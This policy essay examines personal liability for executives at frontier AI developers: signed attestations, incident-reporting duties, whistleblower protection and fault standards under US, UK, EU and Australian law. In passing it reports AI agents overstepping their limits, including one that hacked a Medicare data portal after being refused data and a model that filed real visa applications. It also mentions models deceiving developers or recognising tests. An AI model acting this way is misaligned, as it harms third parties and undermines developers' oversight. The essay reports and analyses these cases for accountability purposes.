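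The version that the California Legislature passed at the end of August still required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement every year while the model remained in use. The statement had to include an assessment of the severe harm the model might cause and the risk that the developer's safety protocol would fail to prevent that harm even if everyone followed it. The signer also had to describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials they had read and the testing behind the statement, and give contact details for any outsiders they had relied on.

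This last requirement was better than the perjury clause, which had been dropped, because it created a written record of the officer's inquiry that a regulator could compare with the company's files. An officer who had read only a two-page summary would have had to say so. But the first statement was not due until 30 days after the developer released the model or began using it for purposes beyond training and evaluation, which was too late for a signer with doubts to prevent the release.

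Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and might give the public a false sense of security. His veto message contained no objection to the signature requirement.

### False statements under the current state laws

SB 53, which Wiener wrote the following year, does not require a signed statement of compliance. According to the text published by CounselStack, it instead forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements, whether in blog posts or official filings, about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers to make such statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks.

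The exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose Ketterby announces that its tests found no sign that a model could help make a biological weapon. If a new technique later reveals that ability, the statement was probably still reasonable when Ketterby made it. If Ketterby had run only half of the planned tests and didn't mention this, the statement would be hard to call reasonable, even if the spokesperson was sincere. According to the law firm Clark Hill, false information in a developer's disclosure filing in Illinois can cost $1,000 a day, with a similar exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

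These rules penalise the developer, so nobody needs to establish which employee made the statement. That makes them easier to enforce against a company, but it gives no individual a particular reason to check that the statement is true. Requiring an executive to sign would give that person a reason, and would also force the company to specify which commitments the statement covers. Anthropic, for example, has a compliance framework for SB 53 and a separate voluntary policy that may go further, so an officer who signed that "we followed our safety policy" would need to say which one.

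### Signatures in the federal bills

The most prominent federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires several signatures, but none from a developer's executives. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Each year, an audit checks whether a large developer complied with its safety framework, and the lead auditor signs the results. The largest developers must also hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. At least every six months, that organisation's lead partner signs a report stating that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the organisation was qualified, had no conflicts of interest and followed the assessment rules.

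The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the lead partner has another seven days to sign an opinion on whether the fixes are adequate. The developer sends its own report to the Department of Commerce without any officer's signature. Sarbanes-Oxley relies more on insiders, because the chief executive decides what the company shows the auditor. An AI evaluator depends on the developer in the same way, so it is odd that the bill requires only outsiders to sign.

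The outsider might also face little penalty for a false signature. The bill forbids a verification organisation to knowingly make a material misrepresentation but sets no fine for doing so. The main sanction would be the loss of its licence. The organisation would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

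The bill's ban on false statements by developers is narrower than California's. It covers the report that accompanies a new or substantially modified model and applies only to statements that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading. A separate provision penalises material misrepresentations in the reports that the very largest developers file after an assessment. The bill's only prison term, of up to ten years, is for people who wilfully break an emergency order to restrict a model, or direct others to break it.

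Executives who lie to the Department of Commerce would still risk prison, generally for up to five years, under a much older law that makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency. The law doesn't require a signature, but without one, a prosecutor must work out who supplied the false sentence in a report that dozens of people edited. Having the responsible executive sign the report would make this existing crime easier to prove.

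The bill also has a preemption clause aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The clause would probably bar states from requiring executives to attest to their companies' safety disclosures. But LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the bill as pending in committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

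Anthropic (2026) comes closer to a signature rule in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of policy proposals from June. Covered developers would certify to a government agency every year that they had complied with their safety frameworks, and would face civil penalties for material misrepresentation. Each framework would also have to name the corporate officer "primarily accountable" for carrying it out. The proposal doesn't require this officer to sign the yearly statement, but one added sentence could do so.

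In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked to the press. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the draft represented the June proposals. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises the draft for letting outside evaluators vouch for their own qualifications, with no licence or minimum standard. The criticism also applies to attestations by executives, because an executive's signed statement that a "qualified evaluator" reviewed a model means little unless someone else has defined "qualified".

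### What a stock-market listing adds

Executives at some frontier developers, including Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, already sign certifications under Sarbanes-Oxley because their companies are publicly listed. A private developer takes on the same duties once it sells shares to the public. Before that, its chief executive, finance chief, chief accountant and a majority of its directors must sign the registration statement that describes the company to investors, which is the first important signature.

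Signing the registration statement can expose an executive to more legal risk than the later signatures do. If the statement contains a material falsehood, investors can sue the signers without proving that they knew about it. An individual signer's main defence is to show that, after a reasonable investigation, he had reasonable grounds to believe the statement and did believe it. Suppose Ketterby says in its registration statement that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before anyone uses it, but its engineers routinely use untested models. If the falsehood mattered to investors, the chief executive could be personally liable unless he had made a proper effort to find out.

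After the listing, executives' statements about controls apply to all the information that the company must disclose, including serious risks to the business. For example, in 2021 the SEC fined First American, which insures property buyers and lenders against defects in legal ownership, about $490,000 for inadequate disclosure controls. Its security staff had known for months about a flaw that exposed customers' documents, but the senior executives responsible for the company's public statements didn't learn that the staff had known. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be an evaluator's warning that never reached the people who wrote to investors.

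Like securities fraud law, these duties protect investors, not the public. Ketterby's executives could sign truthfully even if the company had broken its safety framework in a way that endangered people but wasn't material to shareholders. A listing would give developers useful habits of checking and signing, but it can't replace an attestation about safety.

### An attestation for a model release

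Ketterby's chief executive is about to release the model from the earlier examples. The researchers trained it further on 10 March, after the safety tests. The head of safety wanted three more weeks of testing, and the chief executive has allowed one. The table lists statements that a regulator might ask him to sign.

| Proposed sentence | Would a careful officer sign? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| I approved the release of the model version whose digital fingerprint appears below. | Yes | It describes his own decision. |
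| I read the full test report and the head of safety's written advice on 18 March. | Yes, if he did | He knows whether it is true, and the files can confirm it. |
| After the training on 10 March, the head of safety decided which tests to repeat, and her team repeated them. | Yes, with her signature | She can vouch for it directly. |
| The head of safety asked for three more weeks of testing. I allowed one, for the reasons attached. | Yes | It is uncomfortable but true. |
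| Ketterby completed every test that its safety framework of 1 January requires, except those listed below. | Yes, after checking | The framework lists the tests, and he can disclose any gaps. |
| To my knowledge, after asking the people named below, this statement omits no result that would materially change the assessment of risk. | Yes, after asking them | The qualifier is fair because he must show whom he asked. |
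| I believe, for the reasons attached, that the safeguards meet the standard in our framework. | Yes, if he believes it | It is an opinion, and readers can examine its basis. |
| The model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. | No | Tests can miss an ability that the model has. |
| The model behaves the same way whether or not we are testing it. | No | Nobody can yet establish this reliably. |
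| The model is safe. | No | It has no agreed meaning and no limit. |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights. Any change to the weights changes the code, so an inspector can tell whether Ketterby released the same model its team tested. This would catch a model that was trained further after its last test.

The sentence about belief needs care. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a registration statement, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. If Ketterby's chief executive believes the safeguards are adequate, but his head of safety has told him in writing that they are not, he should attach her advice to the statement.

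The officer can replace the two refused sentences about the model's abilities and behaviour with narrower ones, though "The model is safe" has no useful replacement. He might say that specialists spent 400 hours trying to get help with biological weapons from the model, and describe what they obtained. He might also say that the team looked for signs that the model recognised tests, explain how it looked, and admit that the method could miss them. These statements are less reassuring, but a regulator can check them, and an officer who invented the 400 hours could not claim good faith.

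The evaluators below the chief executive would sign for the tests they ran, the head of research would sign that he had reported every change to the model, and the head of safety would sign for the test programme as a whole. Each of them needs the option of using New York's second form to state what they didn't finish or don't believe. If the head of safety will sign only that form, the chief executive may still approve the release, but he must attach her form to his own statement and send both to the safety director on the board before the model is released.

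An attestation also goes out of date. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation would have to file a new report within seven days of determining that an earlier finding was no longer valid. Ketterby could apply the same deadline to its executives. If an outside researcher showed in May that the model could do something the March tests missed, the chief executive would not have lied in the original statement, but he would have a week to correct it.

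## Personal duties to disclose, and protection for those who speak

Executives sign attestations on fixed dates, but staff can discover a problem on any day. Whether a regulator hears about it depends on who is required or free to report it. The law can require the company to report, and fine it if it doesn't. It can also place that duty on individuals, so that the regulator can punish an engineer or executive who keeps quiet. Or it can give individuals only a right to report, which bars the employer from retaliating but leaves them free to say nothing.

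The difference matters most when people inside the company disagree. Suppose an engineer at Ketterby finds that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers, and her manager decides that the law doesn't require a report. If only Ketterby has a duty, the break-in may go unreported. A right to report protects her job if she goes to the regulator anyway, but she still risks her prospects in a small industry, and she loses nothing by staying silent. A personal duty gives her, and above all her manager, something to lose by not reporting.

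### Openness at British banks

The SMCR's conduct rules contain two personal duties of this kind. The first requires almost all staff to be open and cooperative with regulators, which mostly means answering their questions truthfully, producing the documents they ask for and attending interviews. Under the FCA's guidance, an ordinary employee who spots a problem doesn't have to contact the regulator herself. She can report it through the bank's internal procedures and leave the rest to the staff who deal with the regulator. But if someone tries to stop those staff from reporting a problem, the FCA treats him as one of the people responsible for the decision whether to report. A trader who persuades the compliance department not to report can therefore break the rule, even if reporting isn't part of his job.

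The second duty requires senior managers to volunteer anything that the regulators would reasonably expect to know. The misleading letter that led to Jes Staley's ban answered a question from the FCA, but a senior manager who knows of something equally serious must raise it even if the FCA never asks. The FCA considers whether the manager should have realised that the information was important, and whether he made reasonable enquiries before deciding not to report it. He can usually assume that a colleague is reporting problems in the colleague's own area, unless he has a reason to doubt this.

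American nuclear law is stricter on that last point. Under a 1974 statute, directors and responsible officers of companies that build, run or supply nuclear plants must immediately notify the NRC if they obtain information that reasonably indicates a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. They are excused only if they actually know the NRC already has adequate information, so assuming a colleague has reported the defect isn't enough. The penalty applies to officers who knowingly and consciously fail to notify the NRC.

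Bankers have a fairly clear idea of what a regulator would "reasonably expect" to know, because the FCA has published long lists of events that firms must report. An AI regulator would have to write such a list before it could fairly punish anyone for failing to disclose something.

### The Online Safety Act

Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, which covers services including social media and search engines, the personal duty starts only after Ofcom, the communications regulator, sends a company a notice demanding information. Ofcom can require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to make sure it complies. If the company then ignores the demand, gives false information or destroys documents, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent this also commits an offence. The more serious offences carry up to two years in prison. Managers have a defence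 if they didn't know that the company had named them.

This approach is fair to managers, because the notice specifies what Ofcom wants and by when. But Ofcom has to know enough to ask for the information. And a company that ignores a notice altogether never names a manager, so nobody there can be prosecuted for the offence. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its requests. A regulator that already had a responsibilities map would know whom to pursue.

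### Joe Sullivan and Tim Brown

American prosecutors and regulators have brought two well-known cases against heads of security without any special rule on personal disclosure. In November 2016 hackers told Uber they had copied data on about 57 million passengers and drivers. Ten days earlier, Joe Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, had testified in a Federal Trade Commission investigation of a previous breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme for researchers who report flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The commission learned of the breach a year later, after Uber had changed its chief executive. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

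The verdict was narrower than many security chiefs feared. It did not make them personally responsible for reporting every breach. The obstruction charge depended on an investigation that was already under way, and the other charge required both silence and an act of concealment, such as the false agreements. If nobody had been investigating Uber and Sullivan had said nothing, it is hard to see how either charge could have succeeded.

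Tim Brown ran information security at SolarWinds, a software company whose updates Russian hackers used to get into American government agencies. The hack came to light in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and Brown for misleading investors. A statement on SolarWinds' website described good security practices, but according to the SEC, Brown's internal presentations had called critical systems very vulnerable. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about how SolarWinds had announced the hack, but allowed fraud claims over the website statement to continue. The SEC dropped those claims in November 2025 and said its decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

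The case is a weak precedent because no court decided whether Brown had done anything wrong. The surviving claims concerned what the company had told the public and whether Brown was responsible for it. He had warned his colleagues about the weaknesses, and the SEC quoted those warnings as evidence against him. His potential liability under securities law arose from a public statement that didn't match what he knew, much as a chief executive's would arise from signing a false statement. Neither case gives an engineer at an AI company a duty to tell a regulator about a danger, so a legislature that wants such a duty will have to create it.

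### Who must report under the AI laws

The AI laws put the duty to report incidents on companies. SB 53 gives them 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to name the person in charge. The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a powerful model to report serious incidents without undue delay.

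The US government has also started asking AI companies for incident reports. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models, which was supposed to fill out a practice government form, had found the real one and filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that a White House task force then told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and asked a Pentagon official to design a process for doing so. Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government. But as Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script*, companies still decide how, when and what to report.

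They have room to decide partly because the legal definitions are narrow or vague. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet California's mandatory reporting threshold, according to state officials cited in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the legal research group LawAI, explains that three of California's four categories apply only if physical harm or huge damage has already occurred. The fourth covers models that deceive their developers, but only where this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which a developer can't judge with confidence. LawAI would replace these tests with observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls. A personal duty would need this change even more, since few people could safely let their careers depend on judging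 whether a risk had "materially" increased.

### Protection for employees who report

Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers aren't illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 because he wouldn't sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

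SB 53 deals with part of this problem. A developer can't retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and it can't use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, which can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

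But a "covered employee" is only someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the legislature dropped contractors from the bill before passing it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards. The engineer at Ketterby who found the hospital break-in might not qualify if her job was to improve the agent's coding. California's general labour law would still protect her if she reasonably believed she was reporting a violation of the law, but it might not if she was reporting a danger that no law forbade.

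The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses that could let foreigners steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Whistleblowers who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and employers couldn't make staff sign these rights away. The bill was still pending in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen its protections. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it.

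| | Who must report incidents | Whose reports the law protects |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Nobody specifically |
| EU AI Act | The model's provider | Employees, contractors and others, under a general EU directive |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Nobody | Employees and contractors |
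| British banking rules | The firm and, personally, its senior managers | Workers, under general UK law |

Even strong protection can be hard to use. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, and she disputes the reason it gave. Neither outsiders nor colleagues wondering whether to speak up can tell who is right. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in Britain's AI rules.

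### The Medicare breach

The clearest case of late disclosure so far comes from Australia. An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of a public model, was assigned to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026 it failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using emails and texts that the government gave to parliament.

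OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

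The delay had several causes. For up to 54 days, OpenAI's security team apparently hadn't found the breach, and a duty to disclose can't make anyone report what they don't know. LawAI suggests requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would help here. For at least the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the breach and didn't tell the Australian government. A personal duty to disclose is meant to shorten this second period. A 72-hour deadline for a named executive, starting on 12 August, would have required a report by 15 August. The government was responsible for the last nine days, though OpenAI made that delay more likely by using a public inbox.

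Australia's response so far puts no such duty on individuals. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations. It plans a new regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that don't rapidly report cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also suggested an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, but its wording refers to "the company".

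Another suggestion is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". It doesn't specify who would face them, so they could in principle reach executives. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Toby Walsh has called for the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to work. The government intends to introduce its legislation in 2027, so it could still add personal duties. Enforcing them against someone who lives in San Francisco would be difficult, though the regulator could penalise a company that sells in Australia and refuses to name a responsible executive.

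### Whether fear makes people write less down

Critics worry that personal duties will make staff more guarded about what they write and whom they tell, even before anything is reported. An engineer who fears a penalty may write "anomalous network activity" instead of saying that the agent broke out. She may phone her manager instead of emailing, or speak to a lawyer before anyone else. Legal privilege often prevents regulators from obtaining such advice, and sometimes from obtaining an investigation that lawyers direct. The company also has less to learn from, and few objections may appear in its records of dissent.

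There is good evidence that this happens after cyberattacks. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and technical investigators for a 2023 study and found that lawyers often direct the investigation. The lawyers may tell investigators to write down less, or to produce no report, in case a written record helps someone sue. These lawyers were mostly protecting companies, so corporate liability has the same effect and abolishing personal liability wouldn't stop it. Personal liability would probably make it worse, and the SEC's use of Tim Brown's presentations gives security staff a reason to be vague.

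Aviation regulators have dealt with this problem for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports and removing names from them.

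A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension. The FAA can still use other evidence to find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. It also doesn't cover pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

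That total shows that people will use such a system, but not how many would have reported without protection. Denmark is a better comparison because it has figures from before and after protection was introduced. Danish air traffic controllers used to file few reports because they feared punishment and exposure in the press. A 2001 law made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential and protected those who filed them. The air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. A rise that large is strong evidence that fear had kept controllers from reporting, although some of it must have come from the new obligation and the publicity around it. More reports also don't necessarily mean safer flights.

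### Shielding people who report early

The same approach could work at Ketterby. Suppose an evaluator sets up a test environment badly and an agent reaches the internet. The penalty for the mistake is $100,000, and she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that anyone will find out if she keeps quiet. Reporting it would cost her $100,000, while silence would cost her $30,000 on average. If the law waives the penalty for anyone who reports within ten days, she pays no penalty for reporting, and silence still costs her $30,000 on average. An extra penalty for concealment would make silence cost even more.

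The shield should protect her from a penalty, but Ketterby would still have to answer for the breach. It also shouldn't cover anyone who deleted logs or took the risk deliberately. Otherwise a founder could release a model he knew to be dangerous and escape a penalty by reporting it the next morning. For senior managers, the shield would have to be narrower still, because reporting is part of their job.

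The US Constitution provides another reason to protect people who report incidents. The government can't force people to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case, although it can force a company to hand over incriminating records. An executive might therefore refuse to report an incident that exposed him to prosecution, which is when a report would be most useful. The law could address this by barring prosecutors from using the report, or any evidence it led them to, against him. British financial law offers narrower protection. If a regulator compels a person to make a statement, prosecutors generally can't use it against that person in a criminal trial unless the charge is about lying.

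Australia is already considering protections for disclosures by "AI developers and others". These protections, covered in the review's fourth recommendation, are modelled on an existing rule that limits how agencies can use information that organisations volunteer about cyberattacks. LawAI similarly discusses a safe harbour for companies that report to the EU, or a weaker promise to treat them as acting in good faith. A full safe harbour for companies would be harder to justify, because a developer could use it to escape the consequences of cutting back on safety. The case for protecting employees who make mistakes is stronger, because the regulator gains more from hearing about a mistake than from punishing it.

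Anonymity will be harder to provide than in aviation. NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year, so a single pilot's report doesn't stand out. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a description of an unusual incident might identify the team. Staff would need to rely more on the promise not to punish them than on the removal of their names. Sending the reports to a body that can't impose penalties, such as a government AI testing institute, would also help. If the law required staff to preserve the logs and their original notes to qualify for the shield, a lawyer advising the evaluator would have good reason to tell her to keep everything and report quickly.

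## How much fault must be shown

Once a regulator knows what happened and who made the decision, it still has to decide whether that person deserves a penalty. An executive may have broken the rules intentionally, knowingly taken a risk, missed something a competent person would have noticed, or held the job when things failed without doing anything wrong. Different laws set the threshold for liability at each of these points. A low threshold makes it easier to punish guilty executives, but it also means punishing more people who did nothing blameworthy.

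### Intent and knowledge

Intent is the hardest of these to prove. British prosecutors charged Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, with conspiracy to defraud in the LIBOR scandal, so they had to prove that he had dishonestly agreed to manipulate the rate. A jury convicted him in 2015, and he spent five and a half years in prison. In July 2025 the Supreme Court quashed the conviction because the trial judge had wrongly treated the honesty of certain rate submissions as a question of law instead of leaving it to the jury.

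The FCA can use a slightly easier test against people in finance. Under Part V (*Performance of Regulated Activities*) of the Financial Services and Markets Act, it can penalise those who were "knowingly concerned" in their firm's breach. It must still prove that they knew what was happening, and such proof rarely exists for a chief executive several layers away from the work. An AI executive would be even harder to penalise under a test of intent, since hardly anyone who releases a dangerous model wants it to hurt people.

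### Recklessness and failed banks

A reckless person doesn't want the harm but knowingly takes an unreasonable risk of it. The leading English case, *R v G* (2003), concerned two boys aged 11 and 12 who set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. They had expected the papers to burn out on the concrete. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because the boys hadn't noticed the risk, even if it would have been obvious to an adult.

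Britain applied a similar idea to bankers. Under the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, a senior manager can go to prison for up to seven years over a decision that causes a bank to fail. The prosecution must prove that he took the decision, agreed to it, or failed to take steps he could have taken to prevent it, so a director who sat silently through the vote could be guilty. It must also prove that he knew at the time that the decision might cause the failure, that his conduct fell "far below what could reasonably be expected" of someone in his position, and that the decision did cause the failure.

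Lawyers doubted from the start that the offence would work. A commentator in the Law Gazette called it sabre-rattling, and another, in Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law*, thought any prosecution was very unlikely to succeed. Prosecutors don't appear to have charged anyone since the offence took effect in March 2016. They have had few chances because few British banks have failed. The Bank of England sold Silicon Valley Bank's British arm to HSBC for £1 in 2023, after customers began withdrawing their money because the American parent was collapsing. It would have been hard to blame the withdrawals on a decision by a manager in London.

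A legislature could write a similar offence for AI, with a catastrophe in place of the bank's failure. Prosecutors would have to prove that the accused knew a particular release might cause a catastrophe. The 2023 statement that Altman and Amodei signed, which described AI as an extinction risk, shows only a general worry about AI. A founder who never read his test reports would be hard to convict. The offence would also have the weakness of any penalty that comes only after a catastrophe.

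### Neglect in workplace safety

Managers can be convicted under British workplace safety law even if they didn't know about a danger. When a company commits a safety offence, section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes a director or manager guilty too if the offence happened with their "consent or connivance", or was "attributable to any neglect" on their part. A manager consents by knowing about the offence and agreeing to it, connives by knowing about it and letting it continue, and can be guilty through neglect without knowing about it.

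The Court of Appeal explained neglect in *R v P* (2007), a case about a child who died after riding on a forklift truck. The trial judge had ruled that the prosecution must show that a director had turned a blind eye. The appeal judges disagreed, ruling that a director could be guilty if the circumstances should have prompted him to check whether proper safety procedures were in place and he hadn't checked. At an AI company, an evaluator's complaint about rushed tests would be such a prompt.

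Junior staff are unlikely to be liable under this wording. In 1992 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of an assistant manager at Foyles, a London bookshop, under a fire safety law that listed almost the same officers. He had been in charge of the shop that day, but he had no real authority over company policy. An engineer at Ketterby would probably avoid liability for the same reason.

### Reasonable steps under the SMCR

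The SMCR's duty of responsibility resembles neglect, but it is a civil rule, so the regulator only has to show that its case is more likely true than not. It must still prove every element: the firm's breach, the manager's responsibility for the relevant activity, and his failure to take the steps that someone in his position "could reasonably be expected to take".

According to A&O Shearman's *Individual Accountability* (2015), the wording doesn't appear to require a causal link between the manager's role and the breach, although a regulator might consider one before acting. A similar rule would help a regulator of AI developers, because the regulator could rarely prove that two more weeks of testing would have revealed a danger.

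The FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action* compares the manager with a competent one in the same position at the same time, so the regulator shouldn't rely on hindsight. The FCA won't discipline a manager merely because something went wrong in his area. It considers whether he delegated work to capable people, supervised them, questioned what they told him, and sought independent expert advice where he needed it. A manager should inform himself before joining a collective decision. The finance chief who looked only at the price of a shared agreement might therefore be liable, depending on what his job required him to check. The FCA also considers problems that a manager *should* have known about, so he can't avoid responsibility by not reading reports.

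The regulator can lose such cases even when the firm's controls were bad. John Pottage ran UBS's British wealth management business, which had serious flaws in its risk controls, and ordered a full review in July 2007. The FCA's predecessor decided that he should have recognised the problems sooner and fined him £100,000, according to the Law Gazette's *Financial services*. A tribunal then overturned the decision because Pottage had acted reasonably, according to Francis's *Gone to Pottage*. The case fell under the rules that preceded the SMCR, but the test was much the same.

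In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on a letter from the main supplier about its readiness, but parts of the letter described work the supplier still expected to do. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 under a conduct rule that requires reasonable steps. An AI executive who accepts a contractor's promise that a test environment *will* be secure would be making a similar mistake.

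The duty of responsibility looks likely to survive the current reforms. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) lists changes to approvals, certification and paperwork, but none to the duty.

### The presumption that Britain abandoned

Parliament originally planned a tougher rule. Under the earlier text of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a senior manager would be guilty of misconduct if a breach occurred in the area he was responsible for, unless he "satisfies the FCA" that he took reasonable steps. The regulator would not have had to prove he had done anything wrong.

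Banks and their lawyers objected strongly. A&O Shearman describes a worry that good people would refuse senior jobs, or demand more pay or insurance for the extra risk. Firms might also put more effort into creating evidence than into running the business properly. In October 2015 the Treasury announced in a policy paper, *Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, that it would replace the presumption with a statutory duty to take reasonable steps. Out-Law's *Bankers' 'presumption of responsibility' removed from senior managers' regime* quotes the government's assurance that managers would still face "the same tough underlying obligation".

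The presumption, which would have required British bankers to prove their innocence, was not in force when the SMCR began on 7 March 2016. Part 2 of the Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 deleted it before it was ever applied, and the new duty took effect on 10 May.

Tracey McDermott, then acting head of the FCA, said the presumption could have been helpful but was "never a panacea", and that the industry's attention to it risked distracting managers from the rest of the regime. She was probably right about its limited importance. When a tribunal decides what is more likely than not, the burden of proof matters only when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, so if good records exist, the result should usually be the same either way. The presumption would mainly have saved the regulator some work by making the manager collect the evidence.

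German company law reverses the burden of proof when a company sues a member of its management board, so the member has to prove that he acted with proper care. In 2013 a Munich court ordered Heinz-Joachim Neubürger, a former finance chief of Siemens, to pay the engineering company €15 million for failing to ensure that it had an adequate system for preventing bribery.

The case for reversing the burden of proof is stronger at a frontier developer than at a bank. The developer holds nearly all the evidence, much of it in logs that outsiders would struggle to interpret, and Slabe's proposed company offence puts the burden on the developer for this reason. For individuals, a legislature could limit the reversal to executives who hadn't kept the decision records that the law required, so that careful executives could avoid it.

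### American officers with the power to prevent a violation

The responsible corporate officer doctrine, which requires no proof that the officer knew of the violation, began with a food and drug case against Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a small company in Buffalo that bought medicines and sold them under its own label. The company had shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs. The jury couldn't agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The majority recognised that the law might be hard on him, but reasoned that he at least had a chance to find out about the drugs, which his customers did not.

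*United States v. Park* (1975) extended this reasoning to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. When the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him, Park asked his legal department, which told him that the Baltimore manager was dealing with the problem. At the next inspection, inspectors found rodents again. A jury convicted Park, and the court fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, holding that officers must look for and fix violations and also set up measures to prevent them.

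Park's case also established the main defence, which is that the officer was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did have the power.

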